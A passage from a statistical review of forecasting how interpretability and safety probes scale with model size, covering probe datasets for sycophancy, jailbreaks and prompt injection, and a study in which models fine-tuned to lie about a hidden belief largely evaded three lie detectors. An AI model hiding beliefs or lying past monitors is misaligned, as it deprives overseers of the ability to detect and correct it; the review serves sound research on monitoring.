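In a held-out test, researchers fit the trend on smaller models, then compare the forecast with a measurement on a larger model excluded from the fit. Two 2026 studies did this for interpretability metrics. Wu and Wei forecast how well probes would work on larger open models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company Guide Labs trained a series of small models and forecast four metrics for its own 8B model, Steerling.

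### The probe experiments

Publicly available safety datasets were a poor basis for a trend across model sizes. Wu and Wei tested 14 of them with a classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur in a text, and its AUROC was at least 0.70 on every one. On seven, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room for larger models to do better.

They therefore built six datasets of up to a million labels each, from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label:

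- **Truth:** true and false statements of fact.
- **Sycophancy:** a user makes one of those statements and an assistant agrees with it. The probe has to pick out the false ones.
- **Policy violation:** a piece of content next to a rule that it either breaks or does not.
- **General harm:** a harmful request and a harmless near-copy of it.
- **Jailbreak:** the same kind of request inside text designed to make a model comply.
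- **Prompt injection:** the same kind of request hidden in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

The last-token probe reads one layer at the final token of the prompt, while the CC++ probe reads every layer at every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the first has 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. Both were trained on 20 base models from five families, with ten label counts from 32 to a million and three random seeds for each run.

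Each test set has 36,000 examples, so the sampling error of an AUROC of 0.944 is about 0.001, compared with 0.024 for the 400 prompts in Manek's evaluation-awareness study. The scatter around the fitted lines must therefore come almost entirely from the models and the probe training. The metric also seems to measure the same thing at each size. On the truth task, the best layer for the last-token probe was 64% to 80% of the way through the network in all seven Qwen2.5 models, whereas Manek's best layers jumped from one end of the network to the other.

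### The size law and the label law

The size law is the power law E(N) = A · N^(−α), fitted to the errors at a million labels. With each probe, the error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, so the direction of the trend is much better established than for evaluation awareness.

The label law describes how the error falls as a team collects D labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

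With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As the number of labels grows, the fraction shrinks to zero and the error approaches E(N). The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. For the truth task on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400, so the halfway point is about 4,900 labels for the 0.5B model and 400 for the 72B model.

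The label law fits less closely than the size law. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the halfway point fell from 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B, but not steadily, since it was 980 at 3B and 2,100 at 7B. The 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels, where the law gives 0.21. Across all the Qwen2.5 measurements on this task, the label law typically misses by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115, about ten times the size law's worst miss.

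The √N also came from the halfway points of all seven Qwen2.5 models, including those that later served as forecast targets, so the label law's forecasts relied partly on the data used to test them. This probably mattered little, because a version that estimates the exponent from the smaller models alone did equally well in five of six held-out tests and slightly better in the sixth.

### Forecasting the next size

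For each probe, task and family, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models and forecast the error of the next largest. Three families had enough sizes for this, giving 72 forecasts. Of these, 52 (72%) were within 0.02 of the measured error and 70 were within 0.05. A straight line through the plain errors of the two largest fitted models, as someone might draw by eye, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

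A margin of 0.02 is loose when the error is small. On general harm, the law fitted to all seven Qwen2.5 sizes gives an error of 0.009 for the 72B model, so any forecast from zero to 0.029 would count as good. Relative error is a stricter measure, and in relative terms the median forecast was off by 19%.

The natural comparison is persistence, which forecasts that the next model will have the same error as the largest one measured so far. Its forecasts had a median relative error of 26%. Persistence does well over one step because the error changes little between neighbouring sizes. On the truth task, under the size law, the error falls by only 16% from Qwen2.5-32B to 72B, so repeating the 32B error would overshoot by about 19%. The size law's forecast was within 25% of the measured error in 52 of 72 cases, compared with 35 for persistence, and was the closer of the two in 49 cases.

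Forecasts for a whole label curve were less accurate. Of 702 forecasts at label counts from 32 to a million, 47% were within 0.02 of the measured value. They could still help in choosing a probe. On the truth task, laws fitted to Qwen2.5 models up to 14B forecast that the last-token probe would be better on the 32B model below 9,300 labels and CC++ above that. The measured curves crossed at 9,100 labels.

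### How many independent tests there were

The 72 forecasts amount to far fewer than 72 independent tests, partly because the fits are nested, with each including all the data from the one before it. The first Qwen2.5 fit uses the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to forecast 7B. The next adds the 7B model and forecasts 14B, and so on up to the 72B forecast.

The tasks and probes also share models. All 72 forecasts are for six larger models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4 31B. Qwen2.5 accounts for 48 of the forecasts. Its 7B model has a higher error on the truth task than the neighbouring sizes would lead one to expect. If that model is unusual in general, its results are hard to predict in the 12 forecasts that target it, and they then skew the fitted line in 36 more. The tasks overlap as well, since the sycophancy set reuses the truth statements, and the jailbreak and injection sets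 reuse the harmful requests.

To allow for some of this, Wu and Wei used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws from the results with replacement and recalculates the statistic each time. They resampled whole combinations of probe, task and family, 36 in all, to keep the nested forecasts within each combination together. The law led persistence by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39.

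That interval accounts for variation from the choice of tasks and probes, but only partly for variation from the choice of models, because the resampling treats truth on Qwen2.5 and sycophancy on Qwen2.5 as separate draws even though the same seven models produced both. Resampling whole model families would address this, but there are only three families.

The published intervals for α cover even fewer sources of uncertainty, because they come from resampling the three seeds, which changes the training examples and their order but not the models. For general harm on Qwen2.5, the 90% interval for α is 0.409 to 0.415. For truth it is 0.205 to 0.225, whereas the standard error of the regression line, 0.02, implies about 0.18 to 0.26. OLMo-3 also has an interval, 0.13 to 0.22, although it has only two model sizes.

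### From 3B to 72B

A harder test used only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models to forecast error at the four larger sizes, over 11 combinations of probe and task. The table gives the share of forecasts within 0.02 of the measured error.

| Target | Size relative to 3B | Size law | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 4.8 times | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 11 times | 64% | 27% |
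| 72B | 24 times | 73% | 18% |

The law was no more accurate than persistence at 7B, but it held up over longer extrapolations while persistence got worse. Across the 32B and 72B models, the law came within 0.02 of the measured value in 15 of 22 cases (68%), with a median miss of 0.010. Persistence came that close in 5 cases (23%). The 95% interval for the difference between these two rates is very wide, at 9 to 77 percentage points, and both models belong to one family.

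Most of the gain came from the logarithmic axes, so the assumed shape of the curve mattered much more than the third data point. A straight line through the plain errors of all three small models was within 0.02 in 14% of cases, while a line through two of them, 1.5B and 3B, on logarithmic axes was within 0.02 in 59%.

The 68% success rate is close to what the prediction-interval formula says a genuine power law with ordinary scatter should produce. Fitting three sizes up to 3B and projecting to 72B magnifies the 11% scatter of the truth probes, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.4. With a true error near 0.058, about two in three such forecasts would land within 0.02 of it. Three-size forecasts are still rough over this distance, because about a third miss by more than 0.02, which is large when the fitted errors at 72B run from 0.01 to 0.07 across the six tasks.

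### The slope of an unknown family

All of these forecasts use smaller models from the target's own family. For a new family, the height and slope of the line are unknown. The table uses the CC++ fits for the truth task.

| Family | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error multiplied by, per hundredfold increase | Fitted error at 8B | Projected error at 800B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.057 | 0.009 |
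| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.072 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.094 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.106 | 0.048 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.086 | 0.053 |

Small differences in how much the error falls per doubling of model size compound. A hundredfold increase in size is 6.6 doublings, which leaves 16% of the starting error at Qwen3.5's rate and 62% at Ministral-3's. The families also have different errors at 8B, so their projected errors at 800B differ by a factor of six. By comparison, the ends of the 95% interval for a 720B model on the Qwen2.5 line differ by a factor of 2.3. For a model whose family nobody has probed, the choice of which family's line to use adds more uncertainty than the scatter around any one line.

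Part of the spread in slopes is noise from fitting families with few model sizes. Wu and Wei fitted every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. Runs of three sizes gave α from 0.10 to 0.28, and runs of four gave 0.17 to 0.25. With CC++, the exponents of Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 fall within those fitted to Qwen2.5 over an equally short range, so their true slopes could be the same as Qwen2.5's. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any Qwen2.5 run over the same range, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

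A forecaster who has one or two model sizes from a new family can use a slope estimated from other families. Wu and Wei fitted one slope to all five families, with a separate level for each family and task, and forecast each model after leaving it out of the fit. For CC++, the forecasts were typically off by about 24%. But most of those models lie inside or near the measured range, and an error in the slope matters more farther from that range.

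Wu and Wei recommend probing a few sizes of any new model family before using the laws. A developer can do that, but an outside researcher studying a closed model can't.

### Assistants and mixture-of-experts models

The laws come from dense base models. Wu and Wei also ran the last-token probe on 39 other models, but only on the truth task. These results are relevant to the models that people most want to forecast.

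With 100,000 labels, the probe's error on each instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the base model of the same size. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error on the instruction-tuned models in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. The trend still held after instruction tuning, with an exponent of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models. When Wu and Wei fitted only the instruction-tuned models, all four forecasts for the next size with 100,000 labels were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with two of four for persistence. A team that wants to forecast a probe's error on an assistant would therefore do better to fit smaller instruction-tuned models than base models.

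They also probed five mixture-of-experts models, two of which belong to families with a fitted dense line. These two help show whether to use the total or active parameter count. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Its error was 0.044, while the Qwen3.5 line predicts 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count. On that line, an error of 0.044 corresponds to a dense model of about 13B. The same calculation for a Gemma-4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters gives about 15B. Both estimates are closer to the total than the active count on a logarithmic scale, but two small models are weak evidence for where to place a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

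Probe error also fell during pretraining. On OLMo-3 7B, it dropped from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. So if the larger models in a family were trained on more text, the size exponent fitted to that family includes some effect of the extra tokens.

### A series trained for the purpose

The Guide Labs team controlled the training as well as the measurement. They added a "concept module" between the body of the network and its output layer. The module splits the final activation vector into a sum of three parts: 33,732 known concepts with human-readable labels, 101,196 unknown concepts that the model learns by itself, and a residual containing whatever the concepts do not capture. The team tracked four metrics:

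- **Concept loss** is the error in detecting which known concepts a passage contains. Lower is better.
- **Concept independence loss** measures how much the known and unknown parts overlap. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of the model's output scores that comes from concepts instead of the residual. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Known concept alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its label.

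The networks in the series range from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the concept module. The team trained them at four computing budgets, the largest being 3.1 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Within each budget, they trained four to six sizes and gave smaller models more tokens, so model size and training tokens vary separately.

Training Steerling, the target model, took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 246 times the largest budget in the series. But it has 8 billion parameters, only 1.4 times as many as the largest network in the series, so the test extrapolates much further in computation than in size.

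The team fitted two formulas to each metric m. The first uses only the computation C:

m = e ± A · C^(−β)

Here e is the level that the metric approaches with unlimited computation. The second formula uses parameters P and tokens D separately, in the form Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss:

m = e ± (A_P · P^(−α) + A_D · D^(−β))

The table compares both forecasts with Steerling's measured values.

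| Metric | R², computation only | R², joint | Forecast, computation only | Forecast, joint | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.64 | 0.93 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The joint formula had a higher R² than the computation-only formula on all four metrics, but its forecasts were no better overall. They were slightly closer on concept contribution and clearly worse on alignment and independence loss. On independence loss, the computation-only forecast was too high by 0.61 and the joint forecast was too low by 0.93. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the independence loss result as better than forecast, which is true only for the computation-only forecast.

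The joint formula has five constants instead of three, so it can fit the small models more closely without being any more accurate 246 times further out. It predicted validation loss much better than a plain power law did, missing by 0.11 nats instead of 0.47, so a formula that extrapolates well for loss may not do so for an interpretability metric measured on the same models.

#### Parameters or tokens

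In the joint fits, concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, alignment improved mainly with tokens, and contribution depended on both. At a fixed training budget, a large model trained on less text detected concepts better than a small model trained on more text, but its concepts were less well aligned.

A trend in alignment against model size alone would depend on how many tokens the developer trained each size on. Alignment would probably change little with size in a family like Pythia and rise in one like Gemma 3.

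#### Limits stuck at their bounds

Several of the fitted limits e are exactly at the edge of the metric's possible range. The computation-only fit for Steerling's type of model put the limit of concept contribution at 1.000 and that of independence loss at 0.000. The team explains that the small models' curves do not bend enough to locate the true limit, and advises reading these values as bounds. The 90% interval for the limit of independence loss runs from 0 to 3.7. Lower is better for this metric, and it approaches its limit from above, so the limit should not exceed the 1.55 that Steerling had already reached, but much of the interval does.

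The joint formula has the opposite problem with concept contribution. Steerling scored 0.876, slightly above the fitted ceiling of 0.864, which is the highest value the formula allows. The interval for that ceiling extends to 0.882, so it includes Steerling's score.

#### Which checkpoint counts

The measured independence loss of 1.55 comes from one stage of Steerling's training. The loss was 1.91 after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, then fell to 1.55 after training on another 150 billion tokens with a revised independence penalty and several other changes. Instruction tuning raised it to 2.86. The computation-only forecast of 2.16 is too high for the first two checkpoints and too low for the third.

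The middle checkpoint is a reasonable choice because the team ended each small run with a similar phase, in which the learning rate fell to zero and the model stopped receiving correct concept labels in place of its own predictions. But that phase alone cut independence loss in the small models by a factor of 3 to 10, from between 30 and 80 to between 5 and 20. The training recipe therefore changed this metric by much more than the forecast error, although extrapolating from values of 5 to 20 down to about 2 was a success in rough magnitude.

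Alignment is also sensitive to the training recipe. When the team changed how far training phased out the correct concept labels in a network of about 1.5 billion parameters, alignment settled near 2.6 instead of 3.7. That difference is eleven times the computation-only forecast's error of 0.10 for Steerling. The forecast depended on keeping such settings the same for the larger model, which was easy here because the same company made both the forecast and the model.

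The smallest networks in the series also add some doubt. In the 9-million-parameter network, the concept module holds 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling. The team attributes the distorted loss of their smallest models to this imbalance. It could also distort the interpretability metrics, and distortions at this end of the range change the fitted curve most.

### How much the two tests establish

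Wu and Wei provide the stronger evidence because they made many forecasts, recorded them before measuring the larger models, and compared them with persistence. However, their data are unusually clean because pairs that differ in a few words give smooth trends, and nobody has shown that the same laws hold on the messier text that a deployed monitor reads. Guide Labs made one forecast per metric and formula for one model, and gives no persistence baseline. Its small misses on concept loss, contribution and alignment could therefore partly reflect metrics that had nearly stopped changing.

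Training runs designed for extrapolation can predict pretraining loss accurately. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a loss law for models that analyse particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and computing budget. The law then predicted the loss of five larger runs to within 0.7%, though they used up to 113 times as much computation as the largest fitted run. The probe forecasts used only three to six model sizes per fit and had a median error of 19%.

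The largest model that either interpretability study used as a forecast target has 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models have.

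## Missing uncertainty estimates and how to supply them

Wu and Wei checked their forecasts against larger models. Several other papers predict how an interpretability metric will behave in much larger models but give no interval for the prediction. The table compares seven papers on size trends, six of which have already come up. In the seventh, *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four lie detectors on 31 open models for the UK's AI Security Institute.

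| Study | Metric | Models | Size range | Interval or test for the trend | Held-out larger model | Position on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Evaluation-awareness probe | 15 stated, 4 families | 0.27B to 70B | None, a smoothed line | No | The law allows forecasts |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Detector of wrong answers | 3, one family | 7B to 32B | None | No | Expect better results at hundreds of billions |
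| Tigges and colleagues | Components in a circuit | 6, one family | 70M to 2.8B | Correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 | No | Small-model work sometimes carries over |
| Acharya and colleagues | Gap between a probe and the model's answers | 16, seven families | 0.6B to 14B | Correlation of −0.81, or −0.31 (p = 0.24) after a transform | No | Dropped the trend |
| Cooney and colleagues | Four lie detectors | 31 | 2B to 1T | Rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, p ≤ 0.031 | No | Open question for trained lying |
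| Guide Labs | Four concept metrics | 4 to 6 sizes per computing budget | 9M to 5.7B | 90% intervals for fitted limits | Yes, 8B | Forecasts for the 8B model |
| Wu and Wei | Probe error | 20, five families | 0.5B to 72B | 90% intervals for the slope | Yes, up to 72B | Forecasts for the next size |

The table's seven trends were chosen because they bear on the five premises, not through random sampling or a systematic literature search, so the table can't show how common each practice is. It probably makes the field look more careful than it is, because two of the trends were included because they involved tests of forecasts.

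Only two of the seven papers give intervals, and neither gives a prediction interval for a larger model. The two boldest predictions have no interval. Bhatnagar and colleagues write that their trends over three model sizes "confirm" that larger models give stronger signals. Chaudhary and colleagues promise "quantitative forecasting" but do not publish an exponent, which a forecast would need.

### A trend over 31 models, and a drop at one size

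Cooney and colleagues fitted their trend to more models than any other group in the table, including the largest, at a trillion parameters. They used 64 system prompts telling each model to lie and 64 telling it to be honest about trivia questions it had already answered correctly. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

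All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Capability was measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores, instead of parameter count. Spearman's rank correlation between capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. With 31 models, Fisher's method, which is approximate for rank correlations, gives 95% intervals of about 0.07 to 0.67 for the weakest correlation and 0.48 to 0.85 for the strongest. The true intervals are wider, because some of the 31 models are related, such as Qwen3 at 14B, 30B and 32B.

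This is good evidence of a rise, but it isn't a forecast. A rank correlation has no slope, so it can't be used to estimate a detector's accuracy on a stronger model. Even with a fitted line, a forecaster would need the future model's score on the index, which nobody has until the model exists.

The team then fine-tuned 13 models to lie, all built on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the models were really lying, the team discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Three of the four detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lying:

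| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations over the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The fourth, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

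Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the team set so that each of the three detectors would flag 1% of ordinary text. The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its threshold was in the wrong place for them. The kind of lie also matters. When the team produced the same gender secret with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors were again near chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have hurt the Did-You-Lie probe, and the other two probably never worked on this type of lie.

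All of this happened at 27B, well inside the range of model sizes in the trend. Testing sixty models under prompted lying would have given a tighter correlation without revealing the drop. The team limits its scaling claim to prompted lying for this reason. The statistical methods below do not cover that risk either, because each one measures uncertainty only within the kind of data it starts from.

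### Resampling seeds, misses and families

What a researcher redraws in a bootstrap determines which uncertainty the interval covers.

Wu and Wei calculated their slope intervals with a seed bootstrap, which resamples the three training repeats of each probe. For Ministral-3, which has three sizes, the slope α is 0.104 with a 90% interval of 0.066 to 0.140. The ordinary regression formula instead uses the models' distances from the fitted line. The largest distance is 0.006, which implies a 90% interval of very roughly −0.5 to 0.7. That interval is more than ten times as wide and includes zero, which would mean no improvement with size.

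The seed interval covers only the variation from retraining on the same three models, so more seeds would narrow it without providing any information about a fourth model. It also leaves out the effect of choices that every seed shares, such as the chat template. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with three chat templates, and the developer's default gave a substantially higher peak score than the other two. Refitting the trend under each reasonable template would show how much it depends on that choice.

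**Misses.** A residual bootstrap redraws the distances between the models and the line. For Manek's six Qwen2.5 scores it works like this:

1. Fit the line and keep the six misses.
2. Draw six misses at random with replacement, and add them to the fitted scores at the six sizes.
3. Refit the line to these artificial scores and read it at one trillion parameters.
4. Draw one more miss and add it, since a new model will also deviate from the line.
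5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap half-width is about 0.14, compared with 0.25 from the prediction-interval formula. It is too narrow for two reasons. First, the fitted line passes closer to its own six points than the true line does, so the misses are too small. Correcting for that raises the half-width to about 0.17. The rest of the gap comes from the formula's multiplier t, which allows for the chance that six misses understate the scatter. The bootstrap doesn't allow for this, so the formula is safer with a handful of sizes. Skipping step 4, which is easy to do, cuts the uncorrected bootstrap half-width to 0.12.

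**Families.** A researcher can estimate how far a trend depends on the choice of families by resampling whole families with replacement, keeping each family's models together. Wu and Wei fitted slopes of 0.104, 0.174, 0.216, 0.335 and 0.405 for truth probes in five families, with an average of 0.247. Resampling these five families gives a 95% interval for the average of about 0.15 to 0.34. The t formula gives 0.10 to 0.40, so the bootstrap interval is again too narrow. With three families the bootstrap hardly works at all, because there are only ten different sets to draw and one draw in nine consists of a single family repeated.

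Both intervals describe the average slope over families, and the slope of one new family is much less certain. If slopes follow a normal distribution across families, the same five slopes give a 95% range of −0.12 to 0.62 for a new family. With ten times as many parameters, that family's probe error could fall to a quarter of its value or rise by a third. A rise is hard to believe, since the error fell in every family that Wu and Wei tested, but five slopes are too few to show the shape of the distribution's tails.

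### The delta method

Curves with several constants have no ready-made interval formula, and the delta method supplies an approximate one. It works out how much the prediction changes when each fitted constant changes slightly, then combines those sensitivities with the uncertainty of the constants. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, write it as

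σ² = Jᵀ · Cov(θ) · J, with the interval ŷ ± t · σ.

θ is the list of fitted constants, Cov(θ) holds their variances and covariances, and J lists the sensitivities. For the power law E = A · N^(−α), with ln A and α as the constants, the sensitivities are E and −E · ln N, so

σ² = E² · [Var(ln A) + (ln N)² · Var(α) − 2 · ln N · Cov(ln A, α)].

For the Qwen2.5 truth probe at 720B, the bracket is 0.00365 + 0.02578 − 0.01471 = 0.01472, so σ is 12% of the predicted error of 0.035. With t = 2.571, the interval runs from 0.024 to 0.046. Ignoring the covariance would make σ about 40% larger, because a steeper line through the same points also starts higher, so the errors in slope and intercept partly cancel.

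This interval is for the curve alone. Including the scatter of the new model around the curve widens it to between 0.023 and 0.054. The method also replaces the curve with its tangent, so the interval is symmetrical even where it shouldn't be, and a wide one can extend below zero error. The method assumes that each constant could move either way, so it is unreliable when a constant is at the edge of its allowed range, as the fitted floors of zero were in Wu and Wei's tests.

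Nezhurina and colleagues applied the delta method to models that match images to text, using a curve that includes a floor. They fitted the curve to runs on up to 3 billion image-text pairs and predicted that a model trained on 12.8 billion would score 79.6% on a standard image-recognition test, with an interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. Another team had measured 79.2% for such a model. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and that team had repeated its training data about nine times, while the forecast assumed little repetition.

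### A slope for every family

Hierarchical models, such as the mixed-effects regression for pooled families, give each family its own intercept and slope. They are a compromise between fitting each family separately, which is noisy, and fitting one line to all families, which hides their differences.

Partial pooling pulls a poorly measured family's slope towards the average slope. Suppose slopes vary across families with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a family with few model sizes has a fitted slope of 0.104 with a standard error of 0.08. The family's own estimate gets a weight of 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.08²), or 61%, and the average slope of 0.247 gets the other 39%, so the combined estimate is 0.16. For a family with seven sizes and a standard error of 0.02, the family's own estimate would get 96% of the weight.

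Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built a model of this type for benchmark accuracy, with 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. Each family has its own level on four underlying skills, but all families share the same effect of size and training tokens. To get a prediction interval for an untested model, they:

1. draw a set of constants from their estimated distribution;
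2. draw the family's skill levels, given the scores of its members so far;
3. draw a score from a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1;
4. repeat, and take the middle of the resulting scores.

The shared slope is sensible for their data, which average fewer than two models per family. They report that an earlier approach with separate coefficients for each family and benchmark fitted poorly. For probe error, a shared slope would understate the uncertainty, because at least some of the differences Wu and Wei found between families are probably real.

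A statistical model with a separate slope for each family needs many families with several sizes each, and interpretability has few such families. The statistical guarantees of Cai and colleagues hold as the number of families grows, even if each family contains few models. Their 170 families count base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models separately, so their statistical model treats Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as independent when they are not.

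### A prior over the shape of the curve

Every interval so far depends on one chosen formula, but a Bayesian forecast can combine several. The researcher states in advance how plausible each formula is (the prior), then updates those odds using the measurements. If two formulas fit equally well, their relative odds don't change. For the truth probe, the plain power law predicts an error of 0.033 at one trillion parameters, and the version with a floor predicts 0.043. Someone who began with even odds on the two should still give them roughly even odds after seeing seven models, so the forecast should cover both values.

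*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on artificial scaling curves of three kinds: curves that fall smoothly, curves that fall with one to three changes of slope, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. The network takes the first part of each curve, with noise added, and learns to predict the rest. Once trained, it takes a few real measurements and returns a probability distribution for the score at a larger size. It chooses between shapes and numbers of slope changes without a separate fit for each.

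The prior assumes that if the visible part of a curve ends while falling, the hidden part never has a new break. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately because almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, and allowing for one made the forecasts too vague. The intervals therefore don't account for the main danger in the fifth premise, that the curve changes shape beyond the largest model measured.

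They also assume that a rising error will eventually fall again, because loss curves usually do. Applied to an interpretability metric that worsens with size, the network would predict a recovery, so its prior already assumes the disputed valley of confused abstractions. A researcher could change the prior, but nobody has a collection of long interpretability curves to base a better one on.

### Checking whether the intervals hold

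If a method's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of later measurements should fall inside them. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, ran this check on a network that uses the first 20% of a training run to predict benchmark accuracy for the rest, with an interval. They trained it on 144 runs of models from 90M to 1B parameters, each scored on 66 tasks, and tested it on new runs, including Pythia models of up to 12B.

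The 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the measured accuracies. Intervals from a version that used only past accuracies, without the model's loss on individual words, contained 74.6%. Both sets of intervals are slightly too narrow, but this is good coverage for forecasts on unfamiliar model families.

It carries over to interpretability only in part. The network forecasts a later stage of a run it has already partly seen, not a larger model. The test outcomes come from only 18 training runs, so the many tasks and checkpoints are far from independent. Coverage on the hardest cases could also be worse than the 77.6% average.

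If a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, six independent outcomes would still all fall inside their intervals with a probability of 26%. A perfect record on six models is therefore weak evidence that the method's intervals are reliable. Estimating coverage to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent outcomes, far more than interpretability metrics offer.

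High coverage is also easy to get with vague intervals. This check applies the prediction-interval formula to Manek's Qwen2.5 scores, fitting the smaller models and forecasting the next one:

| Sizes in the fit | Target | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 3B (3) | 7B | 0.845 | 0.30 to 1.39 | 0.690 |
| 0.5B to 7B (4) | 14B | 0.738 | 0.32 to 1.16 | 0.754 |
| 0.5B to 14B (5) | 32B | 0.746 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.730 |

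All three scores fall inside their intervals, but the first two intervals span the whole range from chance to a perfect score, and the third spans nearly all of it. A calibration report should therefore give the width of the intervals as well as their coverage.

Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, which builds the interval from the errors of past forecasts and guarantees its coverage without assuming a normal distribution. The guarantee requires the next error to be typical of the past ones, and the error at one trillion parameters is probably not typical of errors from forecasting 14B and 32B models. A 95% interval also needs at least 19 past errors, and an 80% interval needs at least four.

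### What one more size is worth

The prediction-interval formula can also help choose which model to measure next, because the interval's width depends on the model sizes and the scatter but not on the scores. The table adds one model to Manek's six Qwen2.5 sizes and recalculates the half-width at one trillion parameters, assuming the scatter stays at 0.0466.

| Seventh size | Half-width at 1T |
|---|---|
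| None | 0.25 |
| 0.05B | 0.19 |
| 20B | 0.21 |
| 72B | 0.19 |
| 405B | 0.17 |
| 1T | 0.16 |

Adding a 20B model, which falls between two sizes Manek already measured, narrows the interval a little, mostly by lowering t. Adding a 405B model cuts the half-width by a third. Even after measuring a trillion-parameter model, the prediction for the next model of that size would have an uncertainty of ±0.16, and measuring an unlimited number of sizes would still leave ±0.09.

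Surprisingly, the 50-million-parameter model narrows the interval as much as the 72B model, at a tiny fraction of the cost, because under the formula an added model narrows the interval more the farther its size is from the middle, in either direction. But the formula assumes a straight line. A 50M model may be unable to do the task at all, in which case its score would distort the slope, and it provides no information about whether the line bends above 32B. Adding a model at the large end costs more, but it tests for such a bend as well as narrowing the interval.

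The assumption that the scatter stays the same is strong, because six scores only place the true scatter between about 0.03 and 0.13 with 95% confidence. A seventh score could easily raise the estimate and widen the interval. Using more test prompts would also narrow the interval. Removing all the sampling error from the six scores would reduce the half-width to about 0.21, the same as adding a 20B model.

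The same calculation can be done with the empirical slopes that Wu and Wei fitted to groups of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes. The last column gives the share of the error that would remain at each slope after a hundredfold increase in model size.

| Sizes in the run | Largest ÷ smallest | Slope α, lowest to highest | Error left after 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 145% to 7% |
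| 3 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 62% to 27% |
| 4 | 9.5 to 15 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 46% to 32% |
| 5 | 21 to 30 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 45% to 34% |
| 6 | 47 to 66 | 0.201 to 0.205 | 40% to 39% |
| 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 37% |

Wu and Wei conclude that the slope settles once there are about four sizes spanning a factor of ten. That is a useful rule for a metric as clean as theirs, but the ranges at the bottom are narrow partly because the runs overlap. The two runs of six sizes share five models, so their slopes have to be close, and the slope from all seven sizes lies outside their range.

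### Papers that only explore

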